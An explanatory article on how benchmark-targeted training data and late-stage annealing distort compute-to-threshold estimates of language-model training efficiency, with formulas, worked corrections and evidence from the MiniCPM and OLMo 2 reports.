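# How benchmark-targeted training data and late-stage annealing affect estimates of AI training efficiency

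## What compute-to-threshold estimates measure, and how language models are trained in stages

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. This learning takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and the total is called the model's training compute. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less compute. To estimate how fast this happens, researchers often choose a test score, such as 60% on a standard exam for language models, and compare how much training compute a model needed to reach it from one year to the next. The result is a compute-to-threshold estimate. Forecasters use these estimates to judge how soon smaller developers will be able to afford a capability that only the largest companies can pay for today.

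The method assumes that a given score means the same thing for every model. Suppose two models each have 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and are each trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so their training compute is equal. One developer uses ordinary web text throughout, while the other replaces the last 50 billion tokens with textbook passages and four-option multiple-choice exam questions. On MMLU, a widely used exam in that format, the first model scores 55% and the second 62%. A researcher tracking the least compute needed to score above 60% counts only the second model, and the estimated compute for that score falls. The researcher cannot tell from the score whether the second model is also better at translating a contract or finding a bug in a program.

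### Training compute, effective compute and the compute multiplier

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Researchers rarely know the exact count, so they approximate it as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six covers, for each token, roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. For each of the two invented models, 6 × 7 billion × 2 trillion gives 8.4 × 10²² FLOP.

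The formula assigns the same compute to every token, whether it comes from an exam question or a shopping page. If a developer has a large model write training text for a small one, or trains the small model to imitate the large one's outputs (distillation), the usual count covers only the small model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out in its Gradient Updates newsletter that the larger model's help then looks like a gain in efficiency.

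A compute multiplier is the factor by which a change in method or data reduces the compute needed for a given score. In Dario Amodei's example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. Effective compute is the multiplier times the actual training compute. A model trained with 10²³ FLOP and a method with a multiplier of 3 has an effective compute of 3 × 10²³ FLOP, the amount the older method would have needed to reach the same score.

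On a graph of performance against compute, this shifts the whole curve to the left. That description is accurate only if the curve keeps its shape. Some changes help large models more than small ones, so a multiplier measured at one scale may be wrong at another. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines this problem with controlled training runs.

### Two ways to estimate the rate of progress

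The threshold method tracks the least compute needed to train a model to a fixed score. Hernandez and Brown used a version of it for image classifiers in 2020. They rebuilt 15 published models and compared the compute each needed to match AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. For language models, researchers mostly work from models already released. They fix a score, keep each model that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fit a line to the logarithm of compute over time. If the lowest compute used to reach the score was 9 × 10²² FLOP at the start of the period and 10²² FLOP two years later, the requirement fell ninefold, or threefold a year. The method measures catch-up progress, which is the fall in the compute needed to reach a level that some earlier model has already reached. It does not measure how fast the best models improve.

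The method keeps only the model that reached the threshold with the least compute, so a single small model that happens to be unusually good at the chosen test can set the record by itself. The result also depends on how high the threshold is, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. Early models can reach an easy threshold with a little more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. If the threshold is hard, early models might have needed almost any amount of compute to reach it, and nearly all the gain seems to come from better methods.

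The alternative is to fit a statistical model to every release for which score, compute and date are known. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, do this for the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and trace the cheapest models in the same paper. They first convert each score y, corrected for guessing, into log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), which makes its relation to the logarithm of compute roughly a straight line. They then treat the result as a sum:

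log-odds of score = constant + β × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The period effect is the average advantage of later models over earlier ones at equal compute. The equivalent compute multiplier is how many times more compute earlier models would have needed to raise their scores by the same amount. It is M = 10^(period effect/β), where β is the increase in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. If β is 0.8 and the period effect is 0.4, the multiplier is 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2.

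Benchmark-targeted data can affect different terms in this equation. If the whole field adopted it over the years, it raises the period effect and looks like shared progress. If one company used it throughout, it raises that company's effect. If a company used it for a single model, its effect is included in the remainder.

Other regressions measure performance differently. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, avoid exams altogether and look at how well models predict the next word in collections of encyclopedia and newspaper text. They start from a scaling law, a formula in which the prediction error falls as parameters and data grow:

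L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error, E is the part of it that no model can remove, and A, B, α and β are constants (this β is unrelated to the slope above). They then replace N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the calendar year. The fitted growth rates show how quickly the same number of parameters or tokens has come to produce a lower error.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It assigns each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve with the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty. Efficiency progress is then the fall in compute needed to reach a given capability. The scale comes closer to measuring general capability, meaning performance across a broad range of tasks, including those the training data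 was not chosen to serve. But it can only be as broad as the benchmarks it includes, which lean heavily toward mathematics and reasoning.

### The stages of training

Main pre-training comes first and uses most of the tokens, trillions of them, largely from the web. The model learns to predict each token from those before it. In mid-training, the developer keeps this objective but changes the data mixture, usually towards curated text, mathematics, code, and material written as questions or instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers keep some general text in the mixture so that the model does not lose what it has already learned. In annealing, the final part of pre-training, the developer lowers the learning rate towards zero. Post-training then turns the text predictor into a usable assistant through example dialogues and reinforcement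 learning, which rewards good answers.

Mid-training is a change in the data and annealing is a change in the learning rate, but the two often coincide, and the same 50 billion tokens can belong to both. Researchers also use the term "mid-training" loosely. Tu and colleagues note that the developers of one model family use it for the addition of multilingual text and long documents, while others use it for annealing on a special data mixture.

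After each batch of text, the training algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, and a learning-rate schedule sets how that rate changes over the run. Under the warmup-steady-decay schedule, which Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) study in *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training*, the rate rises briefly, stays level for most of the run and then falls steeply. A cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually instead.

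Developers keep their best data for the end of training partly because there is so little of it. Worked solutions and good textbook prose would make up a tiny fraction of every batch if spread over trillions of tokens, but they can fill a large part of a short final stage. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives two further reasons. After trillions of tokens of web text, one more noisy page adds little, so each token of better material is worth more. A low learning rate also makes each step smaller, which reduces random variation in the updates from batch to batch and lets the model learn more finely from that material.

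Later training batches can overwrite what a model learned from earlier ones. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (Bergsma, Dey and Hestness, 2026) tests this by running a finished model over its own training batches in order. In runs with a sharp drop in the learning rate, the model best retains the batches from just before the drop, so the best place for scarce data may be slightly before the end of training.

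A developer could instead leave mathematics and code to post-training, but Tu and colleagues warn that such an abrupt change in data can damage general abilities. The late stage also takes little compute. In the runs that Mo and colleagues tabulate, one developer annealed on 20 billion tokens after 1 trillion tokens of general pre-training, and another on 1 trillion after 8 trillion. By the 6ND formula, annealing used about 2% and 11% of the training compute, respectively.

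### The benchmarks and how they are scored

Six benchmarks recur in this literature. MMLU has about 16,000 four-option questions on school, university and professional subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and mainly tests knowledge. MMLU-Pro is a harder successor with up to ten options per question and more problems that take several steps of reasoning. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic word problems that each take a few steps, and has a published training set separate from the test questions. MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions, sorted into five levels of difficulty, and some researchers use only the hardest, Level 5. ARC (unrelated to the ARC-AGI puzzles) consists of grade-school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model is given the start of an everyday situation and must choose which of four continuations makes sense.

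On GSM8K and MATH, the model writes out a solution and the grader checks the final answer. The other four benchmarks provide a set of possible answers, and there are two ways to score them. Take a question about which gas plants take in for photosynthesis. In multiple-choice scoring, the prompt lists oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and helium beside the letters A to D, and the model picks a letter. In cloze scoring, the prompt contains only the question. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a continuation and counts the most probable as its choice. A model that hasn't been trained on lettered lists may assign "carbon dioxide" the highest probability in the cloze version and still choose among the letters more or less at random.

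Evaluators have conventionally used multiple-choice scoring for MMLU and cloze scoring for ARC and HellaSwag. With four options, random guessing earns 25% on average, so some researchers rescale scores to put guessing at zero. A raw score of 40% then becomes 20%.

### Four kinds of data advantage

Better general data is training text whose quality has been improved without targeting a particular test, for example by removing duplicate pages, spam and garbled text from a web crawl. If a model trained on it needs less compute to pass a threshold, it should also need less for most other tasks.

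Targeted data is data that a developer chooses, weights or generates because it resembles particular benchmarks or raises scores on them. The GSM8K training set is an example. According to Mo and colleagues' table, the developers of OLMo 2, an openly documented model, included it in their mid-training mixture. The model may well learn some arithmetic from it, but it also gets practice in the length, phrasing and typical tricks of GSM8K problems.

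Training on the test task is the wider practice of using knowledge of the evaluation task at training time without using the test items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt introduced the term in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025), and they hold that the practice "is not a malpractice". It mainly relies on targeted data, but it can be subtler than adding practice problems. The developers of StableLM 2 recast some of their existing pre-training data to look more like question answering, which changes the form of the text and need not add new facts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also count implicit cases, in which a developer compares candidate data mixtures by their benchmark scores and keeps the best-scoring one. These cases can be hard to distinguish from improving general data, because a developer may add a filter to remove spam but keep it only because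 it raised MMLU scores.

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. A web page that reprints an MMLU question with its answer contaminates any crawl that includes it, whether or not the developer knows. Developers look for contamination by searching for shared runs of words, but Tu and colleagues say this method misses paraphrases. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check, which compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, including those from GSM8K, by exact matching, near-duplicate search and similarity of meaning. A newly written word problem in the style of GSM8K is not contamination, because it copies no test item, so a check should not flag it.

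## How targeted data changes the compute needed to reach a threshold

Practice problems in the style of GSM8K can raise a model's GSM8K score without any contamination. To judge how far this distorts a compute-to-threshold estimate, a researcher has to convert the score increase into an equivalent amount of training compute, which a short formula can do.

### A formula for the effect

Let s be a model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and let C be its training compute. As in the regressions described above, the log-odds of the score rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. One extra term covers targeting:

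ln(s/(1 − s)) = a + β × log₁₀(C) + γ × T

Here β is the slope on compute, as before. T measures how heavily the developer targeted this benchmark, and is zero if the developer ignored it. γ is the increase in log-odds per unit of T. The term a covers everything else that makes a model efficient, such as a better design or cleaner web text. It also includes any general improvement in the model's abilities from targeted data, so γT covers only the gain specific to the benchmark.

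Now fix the score at some threshold s* and solve for compute:

log₁₀(C) = (ln(s*/(1 − s*)) − a − γT)/β

With no targeting, the term γT disappears and the required compute is higher. The difference between the two cases is γT/β on the logarithmic scale, so targeting divides the compute needed for the threshold by

F = 10^(γT/β)

The inflation factor F is the part of a measured compute multiplier that comes from targeting the benchmark and does not reflect a gain in general capability.

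The slope β is in the denominator of the exponent, so F is larger when extra compute raises scores more slowly. A developer without targeted data then needs a much larger training run to match a targeted model's few extra points. Ho and colleagues found this sensitivity on their combined scale of benchmarks when they took the slope from each of three generations of Meta's Llama models. Slopes of 0.20 and 0.18 gave yearly efficiency gains of 4× and 5×, while a slope of 0.12 gave 20×. They could not explain why the third family had such a low slope, and they trust that figure less.

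F has no upper limit either. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) added copies of the MATH test set to the pre-training text and measured how well models predicted the test problems. With a single copy, almost every model had a lower prediction error than the estimated minimum for clean text, so if the fitted curve holds indefinitely, no amount of compute spent on clean text could match them. Contamination like this is a far stronger intervention than adding practice problems, but a milder version of the effect can occur whenever a threshold is near the limit of what untargeted training can reach.

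### A worked correction

Suppose targeted data raises a model's guess-corrected MMLU-Pro score from 30% to 40% and adds nothing to its general capability. The log-odds rise by 0.44, from −0.85 to −0.41. Mertens and colleagues estimate the slope β at 0.79 for this benchmark in their regression on released models. Dividing 0.44 by 0.79 gives 0.56, so a developer without targeted data would need 10^0.56, or about 3.6, times the compute to get the same ten points.

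Suppose also that a researcher has measured efficiency gains of 6× a year over two years, or 36× in total, and that models at the start of the period had no targeted data while those at the end had this much. The targeted data inflates the total by a factor of 3.6, so the remaining gain is about 10×, or 3.2× a year.

If β is half as large, the ten points correspond to a 13× increase in compute. The effect on the corrected rate depends on how the researcher obtained the 36× total. A researcher who traced the lowest-compute models over time read the total directly from their training compute, so it stays at 36×. Dividing by 13 leaves 2.7×, or 1.7× a year. A researcher who used a regression computed the total from β, so halving β squares the total.

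| | β = 0.79 | β = 0.395 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation factor for a rise from 30% to 40% | 3.6 | 13 |
| Two-year total, traced from the cheapest models | 36 | 36 |
| Yearly rate after correction | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Two-year total, computed from a regression | 36 | about 1,300 |
| Yearly rate after correction | 3.2 | 9.9 |

A flatter slope increases the inflation factor under both methods, but it raises the corrected rate in the regression and lowers it in the traced estimate. This is because targeting accounts for 36% of the logarithmic gain in the regression whatever the slope, while in the traced estimate the flatter slope doubles targeting's share to 72%.

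Uncertainty about the slope β therefore matters in practice. The estimate is 0.79 with a standard error of 0.19, so within two standard errors either way, the ten points could be equivalent to anywhere from about 2.4 to 12 times the compute. The slope also varies with model size. For the large developers alone, Mertens and colleagues find a slope of 1.10 among models below the median training compute and 0.47 among those above it. The ten points are then equivalent to 2.5 times the compute for the lower-compute models and almost 9 times for the higher-compute ones.

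The correction also assumes that the whole ten-point rise is specific to the benchmark. If half of the rise in log-odds reflects a real improvement across tasks, the inflation factor drops from 3.6 to 1.9 and the corrected rate increases from 3.2× to 4.3× a year. Estimating the real share requires either experiments or results from tests that the developer did not target, because the benchmark score combines both effects.

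### When a difference in level becomes an error in the rate

The example assumed no targeting at the start of the two years. If developers had already been targeting MMLU-Pro just as heavily then, the compute needed to reach the threshold would be 3.6 times too low in both the first year and the last, and the ratio between them would not change. A constant amount of targeting makes every model appear to need less compute than it should, but it does not affect the estimated rate of progress.

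When targeting increases over time, it inflates the estimated rate of efficiency improvement. In the worked example, the log-odds of the score at fixed compute rise by about 0.61 a year, with 0.39 from general improvements and 0.22 from additional targeting. A researcher who sees only the total would estimate that the compute needed to reach a given score falls by a factor of 6 each year, while general improvements alone reduce it by a factor of 3.2. If developers then reduced their targeting, the estimate would be too low.

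The effect on estimated annual progress also depends on how many years the estimate covers. A one-time 3.6× gain from adopting targeted data multiplies the annual rate by 1.9 over two years but by only 1.3 over five. A forecaster who extrapolates the two-year rate assumes, usually without saying so, that developers will keep finding new benchmark-specific gains at the same rate.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A regression that leaves out a cause of the outcome credits its effect to whichever included variables move along with it. Suppose that targeting changes with both compute and time:

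T = c + p × log₁₀(C) + r × year + remainder

Here p is the change in targeting for each tenfold increase in compute, and r is its change per year at equal compute. Let δ be the true yearly improvement in log-odds. A regression on compute and year alone will then estimate, in a large sample,

slope on compute = β + γp
yearly effect = δ + γr

and the yearly multiplier becomes 10^((δ + γr)/(β + γp)). Rising targeting (r above zero) enlarges the numerator. If developers target their small models more heavily than their large ones, p is negative and the denominator shrinks, which inflates the multiplier further. Suppose this lowers the slope in the example from 0.79 to 0.69. The researcher then reports 7.8× a year instead of 6×, with the true general rate still at 3.2×.

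Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, analyzes the denominator problem for the 2024 regression on word-prediction error. Developers differ in quality in ways the data does not measure, and they choose how much to train after seeing how good their methods are. He proves that, under mild conditions, the estimated rate of algorithmic progress is too low if this unmeasured quality is higher in models with more training data, and too high if it is lower. Either is plausible, since companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, but a company with better methods may need less data to beat its rivals.

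As evidence that the problem is large, Whitfill compares two slopes for the effect of dataset size, around 0.37 in controlled experiments and about 0.04 in the regression. Taken at face value, the gap means the regression overstated progress about ninefold, but he stresses that the slopes could differ for many other reasons, and the original paper attributes the gap to the scale of its models. In his simulations, a true rate of 45% a year is estimated as 16.5% when the correlation between hidden quality and dataset size is 0.5, and as 93% when it is −0.5. He warns against taking those magnitudes too seriously.

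His hidden quality includes targeting and everything else that differs between developers in the same year. It is defined to have no trend over time, so his theorem covers only the bias that enters through the slope. A steady rise in targeting would add a further bias.

Such a rise is likely on any recent benchmark because developers can't target a test before it exists. If a researcher gives a 2025 exam to models from 2023 and to newer ones, T is close to zero for the 2023 models and positive for at least some of the newer ones. A 2023 model whose developer had already worked on similar tests would be a partial exception.

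### Picking the cheapest model that passes

A regression averages over models, while the threshold method uses only the record-setters, which tend to be the models whose developers targeted the test most. Suppose ten models come out in the final year of a study, and only one has targeted data, which gives it the ten-point advantage from the worked example. Averaged over all ten, that advantage is equivalent to about 1.1 times the compute. But if the targeted model sets the record, the threshold estimate includes the full factor of 3.6.

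The minimum compute needed to reach a threshold also falls as more developers release models, even if the typical model is no more targeted than before. Suppose targeting varies across models in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 log-odds, and that neither its average nor its spread changes over time. The most heavily targeted of five models is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the most heavily targeted of fifty is 2.25 above. At a slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, that difference reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.9.

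Estimates of efficiency gains from real data rise, as expected, when researchers select for efficiency. Ho and colleagues find that efficiency improves 6× a year among the most capable models of their time, and 9× a year when they follow the most efficient models instead. Mertens and colleagues report that the compute needed for 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among large developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when they include small developers. Targeting need not explain either difference. The most efficient model may equally have had an unusually good teacher, or somebody may have recorded its training compute wrongly.

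Incorrect compute records have distorted estimates of efficiency gains. In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher tracks the models that reached each score with the least compute on an index that averages ten benchmarks. He finds that the compute needed for a given score fell about 60-fold a year from 2023 to 2025 by a weighted average over thresholds, or 16-fold by the median. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200-fold, largely because the database contained incorrect compute figures for a couple of models. Scher corrected these figures, and he acknowledges that a method that picks the most efficient model at each level will also pick the largest errors.

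He also recalculated each trend with one record-setting model left out at a time. At one low threshold, where the trend rests on only three models, the estimate ranges from almost no progress to seven orders of magnitude a year, depending on which model he leaves out. Most other thresholds are more stable, and he concludes that outliers are not the main reason for the fast rates. That seems fair for the central figure, but leaving out one model at a time cannot detect a bias that affects most of the record-setters at once, which a general rise in targeting would cause.

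Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind who co-wrote the paper by Ho and colleagues, at first thought that two inefficient models at the start of the trends, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, caused the high rates. When Scher removed both, the weighted average dropped to 44× and the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew the objection. He still thinks the result is too high, partly because developers are more likely to have optimised later models for benchmarks, but he agrees that catch-up progress is faster than the 3× a year reported in the older literature.

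### The choice of test, threshold and baseline

If targeting adds the same log-odds to every model, F is the same at every threshold. If it adds the same number of percentage points, F varies with the threshold. At a slope of 0.79, a ten-point gain is equivalent to using 3.6 times the compute between 30% and 40%, but 34 times between 5% and 15% or between 85% and 95%, because each percentage point corresponds to a larger change in log-odds near the ends of the scale. Converting a data mixture's reported ten-point gain into compute therefore requires knowing where on the scale the gain occurred.

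Targeting may also help small models more than large ones, an effect that later experiments measure directly. A model with little capacity has learned less of the relevant material from ordinary text, so it has more to gain from targeted data. Suppose targeted data lifts a small model from 30% to 40% and a large one from 60% to 62%. Without that data, the first gain would take 3.6 times the compute and the second about 1.3 times. A study with a low threshold, where small models set the records, would then overstate efficiency gains far more than a study of the best models of each year. The curve of score against compute would also be flatter for targeted models than for untargeted ones, so no single multiplier would describe the gap between the two curves.

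The choice of threshold affects efficiency estimates even without targeted data. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the choice between an easy and a difficult threshold could change the estimated pace of progress in image classification by around a factor of ten. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a similar effect in controlled runs comparing the Transformer with the LSTM, the main design for language models before the Transformer replaced it in 2017. The Transformer needs 7.9 times less compute to reach a lenient threshold for prediction error and 29 times less to reach a stricter one, because it improves faster with scale. Targeted data did not cause this difference, since both designs were trained on the same kind of text.

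In Scher's data, the estimated rate at which compute requirements fall depends more on the threshold than on any other choice. The compute needed to score 45 on the index falls about 30,000-fold a year, while the compute needed to score 50 falls 2.1-fold a year. Neither figure is very reliable. The first trend starts with Grok 3, and about a week later Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with far less compute, though no one discovered a large improvement in training during that week. The second trend rests on two models released five weeks apart, and Scher gives it no weight in his average.

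Efficiency estimates depend on the test partly because developers do not target all tests equally. Mertens and colleagues estimate a shared efficiency gain of 7.5× on MMLU-Pro and 11× on the hardest MATH problems over the same years. The difference could arise because developers put more effort into mathematics or because general methods helped mathematics more.

Estimates of efficiency growth also depend on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of increasingly large Transformers that each use only part of their parameters for any given word. Their efficiency advantage grows 63% a year compared with LSTMs but stays at 2× compared with ordinary Transformers. Targeted data can produce the same ambiguity. If practice questions help more at one scale than another, a series of models trained on them can appear to gain on an untargeted baseline every year,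 even though the data recipe never changes.

### Compute that the count leaves out

Developers often have a large model write the targeted data. The 7-billion-parameter model from the earlier example takes 8.4 × 10²² FLOP to train. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters writes 100 billion tokens of targeted data for it. At roughly two operations per parameter for each token, the teacher uses 2 × 400 billion × 100 billion, or 8 × 10²² FLOP, which is nearly as much as the student's own training. If the student appears four times as efficient as an ordinary model, counting the compute used to write the data reduces that figure to about two. Counting a share of the teacher's own training would reduce it further.

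Training a student model to imitate an existing one can take much less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate the earlier model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, a saving of more than thirtyfold by the usual count, which includes only the student's compute.

Researchers disagree about whether estimates of progress should include distilled models. Ho and colleagues exclude them because they want to measure how capability relates to the compute used in the final training run. Scher calls this exclusion unprincipled for catch-up progress, because later developers will use a strong model once it exists, and doing so really does lower their costs. He adds that the exclusion is hard to apply, since developers often don't disclose distillation, and that Ho and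 colleagues get similar results when they include distilled models. He makes an exception for cases where the strong model's owner denies others access to it.

Scher has the better argument about how soon a smaller developer can afford an existing capability, but that argument doesn't extend to progress at the frontier. Epoch AI notes that a developer whose largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP can distil the resulting model into a cheaper one, but distillation won't give the developer a better model for another 10²⁵ FLOP. Even for catch-up, someone has to pay for writing the data.

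A model can also reach a threshold with less training compute by using more compute when it answers. Scher compares two Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The second came out about seven and a half months later, took an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher. But it is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it produced about 60 million tokens on the benchmarks in the index, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. The training compute figures don't include the compute used to generate those extra tokens.

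### Why gains in different skills do not multiply

The error from an inflated rate grows when a forecaster compounds it. Suppose that in 2023 developers find data that cuts the compute needed for a given score in mathematics by a factor of ten. They do the same for programming in 2024 and for questions about law in 2025. Each year a researcher measures progress on the benchmark the field is focused on at the time and correctly reports a tenfold gain. Multiplying the three results gives 1,000×, even though each gain was in a different subject.

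Mathematics, programming and law each take a tenth of the compute they did before. These gains don't combine into a 1,000-fold reduction, because each applies to a different capability. A developer who wants one model to pass all three tests saves only a factor of ten, assuming the three datasets fit into one training run without crowding each other out. A researcher can multiply yearly gains only if each year's improvement also reduces the compute needed for what the next year's benchmark measures.

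Some improvements carry over from one benchmark to the next. The move from LSTMs to Transformers reduced the compute needed for nearly everything a language model does, and it still does so at today's scale. A cleaner way of extracting text from web pages may carry over too. Training on four-option law questions probably will not help much with next year's programming test. Compounding efficiency gains is therefore least safe when they come from targeted data, and a field that changes its benchmarks every year or two will tend to compound such gains.

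Gains can overlap even on a single measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* removes components of a modern training recipe one at a time to measure the effect of each. Multiplying the separate gains over an LSTM predicts a 21.7× improvement, but the full combination gives only 7.9×. These components are changes to the design and training procedure, tested on ordinary text, so the same discount may not apply to data. Still, a developer who adds two sets of mathematics problems, each of which gives a twofold gain alone, should not assume a fourfold gain from using both.

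### What the estimate is supposed to measure

Whether targeted data biases an estimate depends on the quantity that the researcher wants to know, and there are at least three candidates.

One quantity to estimate is the compute needed to reach a benchmark score. A company that wants a cheap model for marking arithmetic homework might care about the kind of problem in GSM8K. If targeted data lets the model reach 80% with a quarter of the compute, the saving is real, and the estimate should include the term γT. It needs correcting only for the uncounted resources used to make the data. The same holds for a government worried about one specific dangerous skill, provided the benchmark measures that skill well, because a malicious developer can collect targeted data too.

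Another measure is the compute needed to reach the score after equal preparation, which means fine-tuning every model on the same sufficient amount of task data before the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gives the reason for this approach: a model may score higher because it has had more exposure to the task, without being any better at it. Under this measure, an advantage from early practice in the format counts as bias, since every model gets that practice before the comparison. A gain from targeted data still counts as progress if it lasts through the shared fine-tuning, as it would if mid-training on textbooks taught a model chemistry that the fine-tuning data does not contain.

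The most ambitious quantity to estimate is the compute needed to reach a given level of general capability. Forecasters usually want this estimate when they discuss "effective compute" or how quickly the compute requirements of AI as a whole are falling. It should include only gains that carry over to other tasks. Chemistry learned from textbooks, for example, counts to the extent that it helps with tasks such as reading a medical report. If it helps only on chemistry exams, it is real progress in chemistry, but including it would inflate the estimate of general progress.

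This distinction helps with a dispute that can look like a simple contradiction. Epoch AI discusses an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that much of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Developers have moved from messy web text to heavily processed and often synthetic material aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. They also buy training data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over $1 billion. Small models trained largely on synthetic text, such as Microsoft's Phi series, show how far the approach can go. On this view, data work is a real efficiency gain because a developer who chooses training text to suit a model's purpose uses compute better, just as a developer with a better architecture does.

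Epoch AI finds a large role for data plausible because model designs have changed too little to explain the measured rates of progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year the later model should be about a million times as efficient, but the differences in architecture do not look large enough to account for that. Better general data may not explain the gap either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a large comparison in which most older web datasets lie within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although the comparison's creators claim a factor of ten for their own new dataset. If data does explain most of the remaining gap, much of that effect would have to come from synthetic and targeted material. However, some studies try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still find very fast progress, which is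 evidence against this explanation. Part of the gap may instead arise because improvements such as the Transformer yield larger gains as training runs grow.

Even if Millidge is right on every point, the estimates mislead when a forecaster treats a fall in the compute needed to pass mathematics exams as a fall in the compute needed for intelligence in general. Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, who have both published widely cited AI forecasts, allowed for something like this, Cotra by lowering her estimate of progress and Davidson with a similar argument. Epoch AI agrees that optimising for benchmarks leads to overstated rates, but "not by that much", because models do generalise to some extent. It doesn't quantify the overstatement, and its best guess for overall progress, 10× a year, has a range from 2× to 50×. Correcting that guess for an inflation factor of 3.6 over two years, or 1.9 a year,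 would leave it well inside the range.

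## What developers report putting into the final stages of training

Targeted data inflates an estimated rate of progress only if developers use more of it over time. The best evidence on whether they do is in the technical reports they publish with their models. A few of these reports list every dataset with its token count, many describe the data in only a sentence or two, and the largest closed developers disclose almost nothing.

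### MiniCPM and the decay stage

Hu, Tu and colleagues (2024), in *MiniCPM*, trained models with 1.2 and 2.4 billion parameters on about 1.1 trillion tokens each. They used the warmup-stable-decay schedule, which later reports credit to them, and began lowering the learning rate after about a trillion tokens. In trials on a much smaller model, lowering the rate over the last 10% of tokens gave the full benefit, but 2.5% was too short.

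The main stage used mostly public web text and code. For the decay stage, Hu and colleagues mixed in instruction data (example requests with good answers), which developers had usually saved for post-training. It included programming exercises from LeetCode and school textbooks and questions.

To test the idea, the developers finished training the 2.4-billion-parameter model from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) in two ways, once with ordinary pre-training data and once with the new mixture. Both versions then received the same 4 billion tokens of instruction fine-tuning. The version with the new mixture scored 50.9% on MMLU, against 44.6% for the plain version, and 42.3% on GSM8K, against 27.7%. Their MATH scores were almost equal, at 5.4% and 5.1%. With the smaller model, the developers also doubled the fine-tuning data for the plain version, which barely changed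 its scores. It stayed eight points behind the new-mixture version on a Chinese exam but was slightly ahead on GSM8K. The two 2.4-billion-parameter versions used the same training compute, so the whole MMLU difference would count as a gain in efficiency.

### OLMo 2

The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, publishes the full training data for its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) covers four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their main pre-training data is more than 95% web text. The developers built a separate collection, Dolmino, for mid-training. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of Dolmino in three separate runs, each in a different order, and averaged the resulting parameters. Those 150 billion tokens are 3.7% of the model's total.

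Nearly half of the mixture is web text that passed a stricter filter, and a fifth is mathematics. The developers added the mathematics because their models did poorly on it after pre-training, and they aimed much of it at GSM8K. About 60% of the mathematics tokens come from TinyGSM, a set of synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, which another model rewrote in conversational English. The mixture also contains the GSM8K training set and 7,924 copies of its problems with the numbers changed.

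During mid-training, the 7B model's score rose from 24.1% to 67.5% on GSM8K, from 59.8% to 63.7% on MMLU and from 81.3% to 83.8% on HellaSwag. Its average over ten benchmarks reached 62.9%. The 13B model averaged 58.9% before its own mid-training, although it had already used about 2.3 times as much compute. The smaller model's lead comes entirely from GSM8K, where it is 30 points ahead, and DROP, a reading-comprehension test, where it is 11 points ahead. The two models are about level on the other eight benchmarks, and even this comparison favors the smaller model, because the larger one's learning rate had not yet been lowered to zero.

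The 1B model differs in that part of its 17-point gain on MMLU from mid-training probably came from learning to pick a lettered answer. After 4 trillion tokens of pre-training, it scored 26.9% on MMLU and 26.1% on the harder ARC questions, which is close to guessing. Mid-training raised these scores to 44.3% and 51.3%. Elsewhere in the same report, a 1B model trained on only 100 billion tokens gets about 35% on MMLU with cloze scoring, which doesn't use lettered options. The fully pre-trained model had therefore probably learned more than its multiple-choice score suggested.

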